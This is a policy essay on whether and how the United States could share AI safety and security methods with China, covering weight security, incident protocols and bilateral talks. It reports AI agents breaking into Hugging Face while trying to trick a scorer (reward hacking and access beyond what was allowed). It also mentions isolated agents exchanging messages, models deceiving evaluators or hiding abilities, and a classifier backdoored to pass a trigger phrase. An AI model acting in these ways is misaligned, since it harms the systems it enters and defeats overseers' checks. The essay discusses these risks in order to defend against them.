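One possible compromise draws on a scale that RAND published in 2024. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five security levels, each matched to a stronger kind of attacker. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in its own *Securing AI Model Weights* that the attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations and that the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack. According to the FAR.AI talk *Security*, a laboratory at level 1 can keep out amateurs, one at level 3 can cope with cybercrime syndicates or disloyal insiders, and one at level 5 could withstand a state that had made it a priority target.

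A sharer could help a rival reach level 3 but no higher. Criminals would then find the rival's weights much harder to steal, while a top intelligence service could still get in. The sharer would therefore keep most of its ability to watch or disrupt the rival.

This line will be hard to maintain, however. Well-equipped third states could still steal the weights, and criminals may become more capable. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and a gang with similar agents might defeat protection designed for ordinary gangs. The rival would need stronger defences to keep such criminals out, and these would also shut out more of the sharer's spies.

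The sharer also cannot keep the rival from reading about the higher levels, because the first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* already sets out requirements for level 5. Meeting those requirements would take Chinese engineers much more money and skill than reading them. It therefore makes sense to withhold only the details of how a particular laboratory implements its defences.

| What the sharer could pass on | Example | What the sharer gives up |
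|---|---|---|
| Public threat categories | RAND's levels and kinds of attack | Nothing |
| General standards | Two people must approve any copying of the weights | Some ease of spying |
| Methods of inspection | A way to check protections without seeing the weights | Some ease of spying, in return for better information about the rival's security |
| Lessons from incidents | Isolated agents may find ways to exchange messages | Hints about past weaknesses |
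| Details of a working defence | Alarm settings, network plans and unrepaired flaws | Its own protection |

Working side by side would probably teach security methods best, but it is a poor way to share them because it can expose other knowledge. In 2026, RAND extended the scale from weights to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give some of this knowledge away. A security engineer who spent a week in a rival's laboratory would have many such conversations and see many screens.

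Either side could also hide a backdoor in jointly developed software. For software that checks whether states are keeping an agreement, Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws in it. The same precautions would suit shared security software.

### Telling a rival about a software flaw

A warning about a specific software flaw differs from other security help because people can use the same information to protect a system or break into it. Who benefits depends on who uses the software and who learns of the flaw first.

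If the sharer finds a flaw in software that both countries use, it can report the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI did this with JFrog after the agents exploited a flaw in JFrog software that OpenAI ran on its own computers. Once a maker issues a fix, every customer can install it, including any in China. The sharer then protects both itself and its rival, and the main losers are criminals and intelligence services that had hoped to use the flaw.

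Telling the rival about a security flaw before a fix exists would be reckless. AI Frontiers notes that leading Chinese firms must assist their government whenever it asks, so a warning to a Chinese laboratory could reach Chinese intelligence. If American users needed another 30 days to install a fix, they would be exposed throughout.

If only the rival uses the flawed software, the rival gains most from a warning about the flaw. The sharer gives up a possible way into the rival's systems and may reveal that it has been looking around them. The sharer benefits only if the flaw could have let a thief copy the weights or let an AI agent escape. If the flaw is in a Chinese laboratory's sandbox, that benefit could easily be worth the lost access.

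AI agents also make it less useful to keep a security flaw secret, since they can find flaws quickly. Suppose an intelligence service is keeping a flaw to itself, and someone else has a 2 percent chance of discovering it each month. The secret would last about 50 months on average. If agents raised that chance to 20 percent, it would last about five months, and whoever discovered the flaw might be a criminal.

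## Would a rival accept the methods and use them?

Sharing a safety method makes the sharer safer only if the recipient uses it. A developer might skip a test for dangerous abilities because it doesn't know how to run one, gains nothing from it, or doesn't believe the danger is real. Sharing the method removes only the first reason.

The break-even rule took adoption for granted. Let $q$ be the chance that sharing causes the recipient to adopt a method it would otherwise have gone without. The spillover cost $C$ doesn't depend on $q$, because engineers can borrow a capability idea from a method and ignore its safety purpose. Sharing then pays when

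$$q\,pH\,[\,e - k(1-e)\,] > C.$$

In the earlier invented example, the sharer gained 1.0 units a year from full adoption and lost 0.6 to spillover, so $q$ has to be above 60 percent for sharing to benefit it. If the recipient would also use its systems 10 percent more, $q$ has to be above about 86 percent. If the recipient has no reason to use the method, $q$ is near zero and any spillover is a pure loss.

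### What Chinese developers already know

Chinese researchers have worked on most of the relevant problems for years. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models and identified 11 research groups that wrote a substantial portion of them. The topics included removing dangerous knowledge from models, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking.

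State bodies also run tests. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed research institution, has a framework for frontier risks that sets red lines, with yellow lines as early warnings. In July 2025 it tested 18 large language models in seven areas of risk. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's self-declared counterpart to the British and American safety institutes.

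At least one company has gone beyond tests. In October 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, and said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement-learning exercises while keeping general coding skills. The company said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). There is no sign that Moonshot needed a foreign government to teach it this kind of filtering.

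Papers and announcements don't show that ordinary company engineers can run a thorough evaluation, which takes considerable tacit knowledge. Sheehan notes that technical research on frontier safety is newer in China than in the United States, where it has deep roots. Chinese developers therefore probably still have somewhat less skill, even if they know the basic ideas.

### What they do

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, grades AI companies twice a year. Seven reviewers judged nine companies on 37 indicators for its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. The table shows the three Chinese companies beside three American ones.

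| | Anthropic | Meta | xAI | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | D+ | F | D− | D− | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | D− | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B− | D− | F | C− | C− | D− |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C− | D | D− | D− | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |

Z.ai and DeepSeek had each received a D in the previous edition. Alibaba stayed at D−. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads a safety institute in Beijing, so the panel wasn't purely Western.

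The grades measure openness as well as safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the grades rest largely on public material, and that Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Other indicators give companies credit for joining European Union or G7 schemes, which a Chinese company has less reason to do. But Z.ai answered the survey and still received a D−.

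A second count, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, looks only at published test results. It covers 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found a safety result for 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

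The 3.6 percent figure is less bad than it sounds. The total averages about 95 releases per company, so presumably many were small models or minor versions, and some came out before anyone expected such tests. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American companies. The missing tests of frontier models are more serious, because those are the models that anyone sharing safety methods would worry about.

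The same count gives a rough indication of whether the 17 Chinese companies that signed safety commitments in 2024 followed through. The number is low, so outsiders have very little evidence that the companies kept their commitments. It doesn't prove that any of them broke their commitments, because a company can test its models without publishing the results.

American government tests support the same conclusion, but a Chinese reader has good reasons to discount them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presents these findings alongside a warning about censorship. Cost and adoption are commercial matters, and the department has an interest in the results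 because it promotes American exports. CAISI tested a newer model in April 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put its capabilities about eight months behind the frontier, which doesn't show whether DeepSeek's safeguards had improved.

Tests by a Chinese body are harder to dismiss as a rival's propaganda. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research organisation, tested 15 models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM families. It rated nine of them medium risk and two high risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The ratings don't show whether American models would have done better, but they support CAISI's view that the safeguards had weaknesses.

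Concordia AI also monitors frontier models. Its main finding in May 2026, listed in its *AI Safety in China*, was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

### Ignorance, incentive or disbelief

Chinese companies seem to have worked on safety where the law requires it. In the FLI grades, they did best on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta and xAI, and badly on risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous abilities. SemiAnalysis found that Beijing's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess risks according to what a model can do. The FLI's reviewers called it "complete passivity" to leave the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance.

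xAI is useful for comparison. It can hire people who have worked at OpenAI or Anthropic and can read everything they publish, yet it scored below two of the three Chinese companies. Living next door to the knowledge evidently isn't enough.

Concordia AI's split between misuse and loss of control would also fit if incentives were the main problem. A company whose chatbot helps a criminal faces angry customers and regulators, but nobody complains about a model's tendency to evade human control until the model acts on it. A lack of knowledge could also explain part of the split, because loss of control is a newer subject and harder to test.

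A rival may also fail to use the methods because it doubts the danger they address. AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. An institution with this view may fully understand the relevant tests and still spend its money elsewhere.

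If a rival doubts the danger, the sharer can provide evidence of it. The think tank's ranking predates July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a detailed account of that incident is direct evidence about how likely such failures are. By September, Concordia AI was reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk. According to SemiAnalysis, China's latest safety framework lists models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or obtain system permissions without authorisation. The timing doesn't show that the incident changed anyone's mind, and the framework still imposes no duties linked to capability.

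Moonshot probably decided to weaken its model's hacking skills before the Chinese government proposed a ban on exporting AI that generates malicious code. The proposal came only eight days before the company's announcement, and a developer has to filter the data before it trains the model. Moonshot may have expected the rules, worried about its reputation abroad, or simply thought the danger was real.

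I think incentive and disbelief explain more of the gap than ignorance does, at least for public methods. There is less evidence about unpublished methods, because nobody can observe how Chinese companies would use methods they have never had.

### Back doors and blockades

A recipient may refuse a method it needs because it distrusts the sharer. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged back doors (hidden ways for an outsider to gain access) in the H20 chips Nvidia sold to China. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Pakistani officials similarly feared that an American lock might contain a kill switch. China's leaders also worry that the United States could use its most advanced models to attack Chinese networks, according to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, published by Tech Policy Press.

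How much the recipient has to trust the sharer depends on the form of sharing. A safety tool that runs on the sharer's servers would be the hardest to accept, because the recipient would have to send its model's answers to a rival and trust the results. An idea can't contain a back door, but the recipient still has to check that it is sound.

Chinese engineers can read every line of an open-source testing program such as Inspect, run it on a machine with no internet connection and change what they don't like. A careful attacker might still hide a subtle flaw in thousands of lines, so a nervous recipient could take only the written specification and build its own version. That would take time, and the new version may lack small corrections that the original developers made after years of use.

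Openness helps much less when the tool is a trained model. Suppose the United States published the weights of a misuse classifier. Its designers could have trained it to allow any request containing a particular phrase, and nobody can reliably find such a backdoor by inspecting the weights. The safer course is to share the written rules and labelled examples, which people can read, and let the recipient train its own classifier.

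Sharing safety methods doesn't help if the recipient distrusts their purpose. A column in the Jewish World Review argues that China already takes the risks seriously, and that the hard part is persuading its officials that AI safety isn't just a way to hold China back. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a Chinese state media article that accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

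Some American statements can be read as treating AI safety as a way to slow China down. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants safety agreements that "would likely place some constraints on China's development of AI". He would also accept "modest" constraints on American capabilities. A Chinese official who reads this has reason to be wary of any method that lowers a model's performance, as safety training sometimes does.

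American companies could make the most convincing case for the method by using it themselves, at their own expense and where others can see it. But the FLI found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached certain red lines, and that some cited their competitors' behaviour. A Chinese company could reasonably ask why it should adopt a safeguard that its rivals are abandoning.

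The two sides may also mean different things by safety. Kimmel says that when Xi Jinping calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting users, or protecting Chinese technology and national security against foreign threats. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* notes that the Communist Party's definitions make up a substantial part of the safety tests the internet regulator sets for Chinese models. A recipient could therefore adopt a shared testing method in full but use it mainly to check what a chatbot says about Taiwan, which would give the sharer almost no added protection.

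### How would the sharer know?

The sharer can most easily check whether a rival has used a method when the method measurably changes an open-weight model, because the sharer can test that model without asking anyone. Suppose a model answers 20 percent of dangerous requests, and a refusal method should cut that to 15 percent. If the sharer put about 900 requests to each version, it would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting the improvement. The test would take an afternoon, far less time than confirming a drop in serious accidents.

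Outsiders will be able to check Moonshot's claim this way once the company publishes the weights, which it planned to do by 4 November. They can test whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is worse at hacking than at comparable coding tasks, and how easily someone could train the missing skill back in.

Other methods leave little for outsiders to examine.

| Method | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
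|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | How often a released model refuses | Whether the shared method made the difference |
| Filtering hazardous data | What a released model knows about a dangerous subject | What the developer removed |
| Tests before release | Published results, if another tester can repeat them | Tests the developer ran and didn't publish |
| Containing AI agents | Almost nothing until an agent escapes | Daily practice inside the company |
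| Protecting model weights | Almost nothing until someone steals them | Daily practice inside the company |

Company announcements are poor evidence that a rival is using safety methods. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a new top-level unit at TikTok's owner, on the same level as Seed, the company's main AI research team. The new unit doesn't necessarily show progress on safety, because the duties TechNode lists are finding, generating, cleaning and grading data for the company's models, which is also how a developer makes a model more capable.

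A promise is even weaker if it depends on something nobody can observe. In 2015 China and the United States each promised not to support cyber theft of business secrets "with the intent of" helping its own companies compete. Kimmel calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A promise to publish the results of a named test before each release would be much easier to check.

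Sheehan thinks conversation can supply some of the missing information. The Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk very seriously, but over several meetings it often becomes clear whether the Chinese side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. He calls this confidence in the other side's understanding, which doesn't require trust in its intentions. Anyone sharing safety methods also needs to know whether the other government will act, because a well-informed official may work for a government that has decided to do nothing.

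*MAD problem* raises the possibility of both countries using the same tests and keeping the results private. Ding points out that data used to monitor safety is hard to tell apart from information that matters for AI development, so private results would ease fears of leaks. But neither side would know whether the other had run the tests. The arrangement suits methods that a recipient wants for its own protection, because the sharer has less need to check that they are used.

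If the sharer can't check whether the recipient uses a method, it should plan as though the recipient had ignored it. An American hospital shouldn't weaken its defences just because a Chinese laboratory has received good advice on containing agents. The sharer should also choose methods with very little spillover, because a low $C$ makes sharing worthwhile when $q$ is small or unknown. Offering some other concession in exchange for adoption probably won't work. Sheehan argues that the United States should refuse to trade looser chip controls for Chinese promises on safety, because a half-hearted effort won't solve a problem that keeps changing.

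### What the United States could learn from China

The rival could also supply methods of its own. According to Sheehan, China has spent four years building the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations without dramatically slowing its companies. Developers must register their models and submit them for testing, and experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards. The system began as a way to control online information, and regulators have since extended it to include labels on AI-generated content, strict rules for companion chatbots and early safeguards for agents.

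Officials who run such a system learn things that a statute doesn't teach, such as how many staff it takes to test models and which incidents companies fail to report. American regulators who start later could avoid some mistakes by asking these officials.

China's response to OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly in early 2026, is a good example. Chinese security agencies first issued warnings, and one newspaper report of a warning was forwarded more than 100,000 times on WeChat. According to the AI Safety in China newsletter, the response then shifted to practical help. The national computer emergency team wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers, and a standards committee drafted a guide covering the agent from installation to removal. An industry alliance focused on cloud providers, which can enforce precautions for many customers at once.

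Other parts of the Chinese system are less developed. A standards body has published guidelines for responding to AI emergencies, but another issue of AI Safety in China notes that they mention frontier risks only briefly. In April 2026, ten government bodies finalised measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects in advance, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. It would be useful to learn whether the committees ever stop a project.

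Chinese technical work could help too. Concordia AI's October 2026 brief covers how DeepSeek limits reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task. OpenAI's agents were trying to trick a scorer when they broke into Hugging Face, so a better remedy would be useful wherever it came from.

American officials would have to separate the useful procedures in China's approach from their political purpose. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes leading Chinese models that refuse questions about Tiananmen and Xinjiang or repeat the official line. Sheehan agrees that much of China's approach conflicts with American values on free speech. A registration form or a reporting deadline can work without the political content, but the tests need more care because so much of their content is political.

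China may also restrict what leaves the country. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists a ban on exporting especially accurate systems for detecting deepfakes in data that crosses China's borders, and export licences for AI that finds flaws in software. Both technologies can protect people, so Beijing seems to have also concluded that some safety tools are too sensitive to share. One criterion for restricting a model is ranking in the world's top ten on measures that include safety, so a Chinese developer could make its model harder to export by making it safer.

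The draft wouldn't cover open-source technology or research already in the public domain, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Companies already have to register exports of everything else on the list in advance while the government collects comments, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A published Chinese paper on agent failures could therefore reach California as easily as before, while an unpublished tool might need a licence.

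Two-way exchange would make American offers easier to accept. A Chinese official who suspects that safety is a pretext for holding China back would have less reason to if Americans were asking how China's registration system works and then copying parts of it. American engineers and officials would also face the recipient's problem of deciding whether to trust a testing tool from a rival. They would probably want to read the code and build their own.

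## What could be shared first, and what do the United States and China exchange now?

Two rivals that distrust each other would sensibly begin with help that does little damage if the distrust proves justified. To identify such help, Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas of technical safety work against four risks. They concluded that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on shared protocols and on methods for verifying claims about AI systems than on research infrastructure or evaluations. The American and Chinese governments haven't followed this order. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected an exchange of practices for testing models, which falls under evaluations, one of the two harder areas.

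### Four risks in four areas

Joint work risks advancing the capabilities of the world's best AI systems or helping the rival catch up with the leader. It could also reveal secrets unrelated to AI, such as the weak points of a power grid, or give a partner with bad intentions a way to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in software that both countries use.

A verification mechanism confirms or refutes a claim that someone has already made. If a company says it trained a model on a particular collection of documents, a verifier checks that claim, while an evaluator without a claim to check has to find out what the model was trained on. The verifier learns little beyond what the company chose to state. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another fly unarmed aircraft over their territory. The aircraft may carry only sensors of an agreed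 resolution, and the country below may inspect them before the flight. Similarly, a method for confirming how much computing power went into a model wouldn't reveal how to train a better one.

Protocols are written procedures, such as what a developer should do when a model crosses a danger threshold. Rivals who write one together mostly put what both already know into a common form, so neither has to reveal secrets or give the other access to its systems. Bucknall and colleagues also count joint reviews of the science as protocols. The United States and China were among the 30 countries that contributed to one such review, an interim report on the safety of advanced AI, in May 2024.

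Infrastructure means the tools and computers that safety researchers use. Some experiments need so many expensive chips that countries might build a shared computing centre, as European countries built CERN for physics. The same chips could train a dangerous model, but the partners could see some of what the others were running, which would make it harder for a rival to gain a secret advantage there.

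Evaluations count as difficult mainly because elicitation techniques can improve ordinary products, and because a score for a dangerous ability gives a developer something to aim at. This table condenses the reasoning:

| Area | Advances the frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes other secrets | Opens a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely if it only confirms known claims | Unlikely, for the same reason | Possible, since inspectors see chips and guards | A hidden flaw could let a cheat pass |
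| Protocols | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Avoidable if the text stays general | Either side could steer a standard to its own advantage |
| Infrastructure | Possible, since many tools have several uses | Possible, but partners might notice | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of shared computers, or back doors |
| Evaluations | Indirectly, if developers chase scores | Possible through elicitation | Depends on what the test covers | Small for shared questions, larger for access to models |

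### Where the ranking is open to challenge

The ranking covers only the risks of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues say they didn't investigate the benefits of each area. In terms of the break-even rule, they examined $C$ but not the safety gain it is compared with.

Sharing a protocol carries little risk because it records what both sides already know, though for the same reason it teaches the recipient little. It could still make the sharer safer if the recipient knows how to run a test but has no reason to do so, as seems to be the case for several Chinese developers. A regulator could enforce an agreed procedure, and a safety team could cite it to justify running the test. Protocols would then work almost entirely by raising $q$, the chance that the recipient uses a method.

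Verification has a different weakness because it is only useful when there is an agreement to verify. The United States and China have no treaty limiting how much computing power a developer may use, so even a perfect method of measuring it would currently have no limit to check against. Supporters could reply that the method has to exist before anyone will sign such a treaty. But Bucknall and colleagues themselves describe the hardware methods as nascent, and call mathematical proofs that an AI system meets a specification severely underdeveloped for language models and complex agents.

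Checking hardware can also be more intrusive than the overall ranking suggests. An inspector who confirms the number of chips in a data centre may see how the owner guards the site. For a government that fears sabotage, exposing those defences could be worse than a rival learning a few elicitation techniques.

Projects within one area may differ in risk more than the areas themselves do. A test for biased answers and a test for cyberattacks are both evaluations, but only the second touches on national security. Infrastructure likewise includes both a free testing program such as Inspect and a shared computing centre. Bucknall and colleagues say that rivals could probably cooperate on evaluating control systems, the programs that watch what an AI does and step in when it misbehaves, without the usual risks of testing models directly. A government that refused all cooperation on evaluations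 would lose this project. If it approved all verification, it would have to admit inspectors to its data centres. The four risks are therefore more useful for judging a particular project than for ranking whole fields.

Even a harmless protocol can be used for commercial advantage. World Trade Organization rules push countries to use international standards instead of their own, to prevent favouritism. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese actors have used these rules to justify making foreign companies in China follow standards that Chinese actors had largely pushed through themselves. The researchers consider such misuse the exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

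### What others would start with

In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) suggest topics that experts could discuss without leaking sensitive information, such as what particular countries have learned from regulating AI. Elmgren, in RAND's commentary, also prefers to start with non-technical matters. On the Chinese side, Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state-linked research institute in Beijing, is similarly cautious and would start by having the two countries share terms for describing AI risks but not core technology.

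*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries and finds overlapping concerns about, for example, the transparency and reliability of AI systems. This is a sensible way to find methods that a recipient would use, but the same words, such as Xi's "secure and controllable", can mean different things in Washington and Beijing.

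In Sheehan's approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons, and the two talk about what they are doing. This doesn't require a bargain, so neither country has to prove that it kept a promise, but nothing obliges either to act on what it hears. Unlike Elmgren, Sheehan would include technical talks on testing.

A Chinese-language Caixin article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggests that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This falls between the other proposals because it is partly legal and partly technical. Officials can discuss a legal duty to test whether each new model can help with bioweapons without exchanging any test questions. But they need engineers to help decide what counts as an adequate test, and the duty means little until that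 is settled.

Most of the disagreement is about that step from rules to testing. Elmgren and Liu would probably stop before it, Sheehan would take it carefully, and the Center for American Progress has suggested going further by sharing AI research itself.

### Which way to send it

The channel can matter as much as the subject, because the same lesson reveals different things depending on who delivers it.

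Open publication doesn't require the rival's permission. The rival's engineers can check a paper or program in their own time, without meeting anyone. But publication also reaches criminals and every other government, and it can't be undone. It suits lessons that would be harmless in anyone's hands, such as the warning that supposedly isolated AI agents may leave messages for one another. The sharer gets no reply, however, and may never learn whether anyone used the lesson.

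Experts in a Track II dialogue can ask questions and find out what the other side misunderstands, but they can't commit their governments to anything. At a recent dialogue in Venice, Western and Chinese academics identified verification as a promising subject for joint research. Participants also need to be careful about what they say. Bucknall and colleagues describe national guidelines that tell academics to check a foreign partner's military links, consult sanctions lists and look up which technologies are under export control. Few of these guidelines address risks specific to AI safety work, so a researcher who follows every rule could still pass on a valuable elicitation technique.

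Official talks can produce commitments and, in principle, cover secret material. They also let each government learn about the other. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue that safety talks offer Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument is useful in Congress, but in Beijing it sounds like a description of spying. Official talks also depend on the rest of the relationship between the two countries, from tariffs to Taiwan.

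A third country can reduce some of the suspicion. China may be more willing to use a testing program made in Singapore than one made in the United States, and Britain led the work on the 2024 scientific report to which both China and the United States contributed. Both sides might also send sensitive incident reports to a neutral body that compares them and publishes only the general lessons. That body would then hold secrets from both countries, which would give thieves another target. The existing network of government testing bodies can't currently fill this role because China isn't a member.

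These channels work best together. Academics can develop a method in public, a third country can try it out, and officials can then agree to use it with little left to leak, because the method is already public.

### An incident report, worked through

A protocol for reporting AI incidents is a good test of the framework because it belongs to one of the easier areas and both governments say they want one. Bucknall and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies keep secret. Rivals would need to agree on what counts as an incident, how serious one must be to require a report, what the report must include, and who receives it.

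Suppose that AI agents run by an American company break into a hospital network in Shanghai. A minimal alert would give the date of the break-in and the internet addresses the hospital should block. It would also state that the company has shut the agents down and that no government ordered the break-in. It would leave out the model's name and the method of attack.

The alert wouldn't advance the frontier, since nobody can build a better model from a date and some addresses. It would reveal that an American model can break into a hospital's computers, and so something about the American lead, though China could learn much of that from the hospital's own records. It might expose a secret if it named an unfixed software flaw, so the company should report the flaw to the software's maker first.

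A bigger problem is that governments could misuse the channel. A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could use it to blame a runaway agent. Either side could also send innocent-looking questions to find out which of its real intrusions the other had noticed. Chinese officials would want evidence before believing the alert, such as the company's records of its instructions to the agents. Those records would reveal far more about the model and its safeguards than the alert did.

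The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows why such a protocol should let the victim's government make inquiries as well as receive alerts. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own agents until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If the two companies had been in rival countries, a rule requiring an alert within a day of discovery would have allowed the alert to come as late as five days after the disclosure. With a right to inquire, the victim's government could have asked on the day of the disclosure whether the agents came from the other country, prompting OpenAI to check.

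Setting the threshold for alerts is also difficult. Suppose a country has 500 minor incidents and 5 serious ones a year (these figures are invented). A loose threshold triggers alerts for all 5 serious incidents and 4 percent of the minor ones, so the rival receives 25 alerts, of which 5 matter. A strict threshold triggers alerts for only 4 of the serious incidents and 1 percent of the minor ones, so the rival receives 9. Officials would take the 9 alerts more seriously, but between nuclear powers, missing a serious incident is probably worse than sending 15 unnecessary alerts.

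An alert reduces $H$, the harm in the break-even rule, by making the victim's government less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Unlike most of the methods considered so far, it doesn't make the accident itself less likely. It also adds almost nothing to $C$. The recipient's honesty can be partly checked, since a victim that traces a break-in to the other country will know whether an alert arrived. Judged by the framework's questions, a minimal incident protocol is about as good a first step as rivals are likely to find.

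### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping. The two governments held a dedicated dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and planned more. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe the agreement as also keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. That would be a much broader promise, because a human could control the decision and still base it on a warning from an AI.

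None of this transferred a safety method. It was coordination in Bucknall and colleagues' sense, without any joint work.

The Trump administration returned to the subject at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports Bessent's statement that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "non-state actors". That aim resembles the security help discussed earlier, but it would be hard to reconcile with what Chinese companies that publish their weights do now. The protocol would require them to change how they do business, which is much more than learning a method.

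Bessent also said the United States could hold these talks "because we are in the lead". The two countries signed nothing on AI at the summit, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

The next contact came in September, as part of the trade talks. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the two sides. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) carries the Chinese state news agency's description of the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this the two countries' first AI dialogue, which is accurate only if the Geneva talks are excluded.

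Xi then visited the White House. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes him urging safeguards on 24 September while Trump resisted curbs. They still agreed on a continuing dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) reports, citing Reuters. China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

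The two governments use different names for their dialogue. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Chinese accounts still say "artificial intelligence".

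This question of wording supports Liu's case for settling terms early. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability. No such system carried out July's break-in at Hugging Face, so the incident channel would not have covered it if the channel were limited to superintelligence in that sense. The Trump administration seems to use the term for AI in general, and a protocol would have to define it that way.

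### November 2026

Bessent set out what the Americans wanted from the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. In his prepared remarks, which appear in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as well as practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the same sentence and adds that the two countries were still establishing the direct channel for warnings about serious incidents.

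This is the closest either government has come to endorsing the proposal to share safety methods. Its significance depends on what "best practices" covers. A four-page document might tell developers to test a model before release, try each task many times, repeat the tests with the safeguards switched off and have a second team check the results. Bucknall and colleagues would probably treat such a document as a protocol that carries very little risk. If the two countries also exchanged tasks, scoring programs and elicitation techniques, they would be cooperating on evaluations, and the country sharing them would risk teaching the abilities it wanted to test for.

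The incident channel was equally undefined. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported a week after the speech that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. The channel won't stop an accident from turning into a crisis if nobody has orders to respond.

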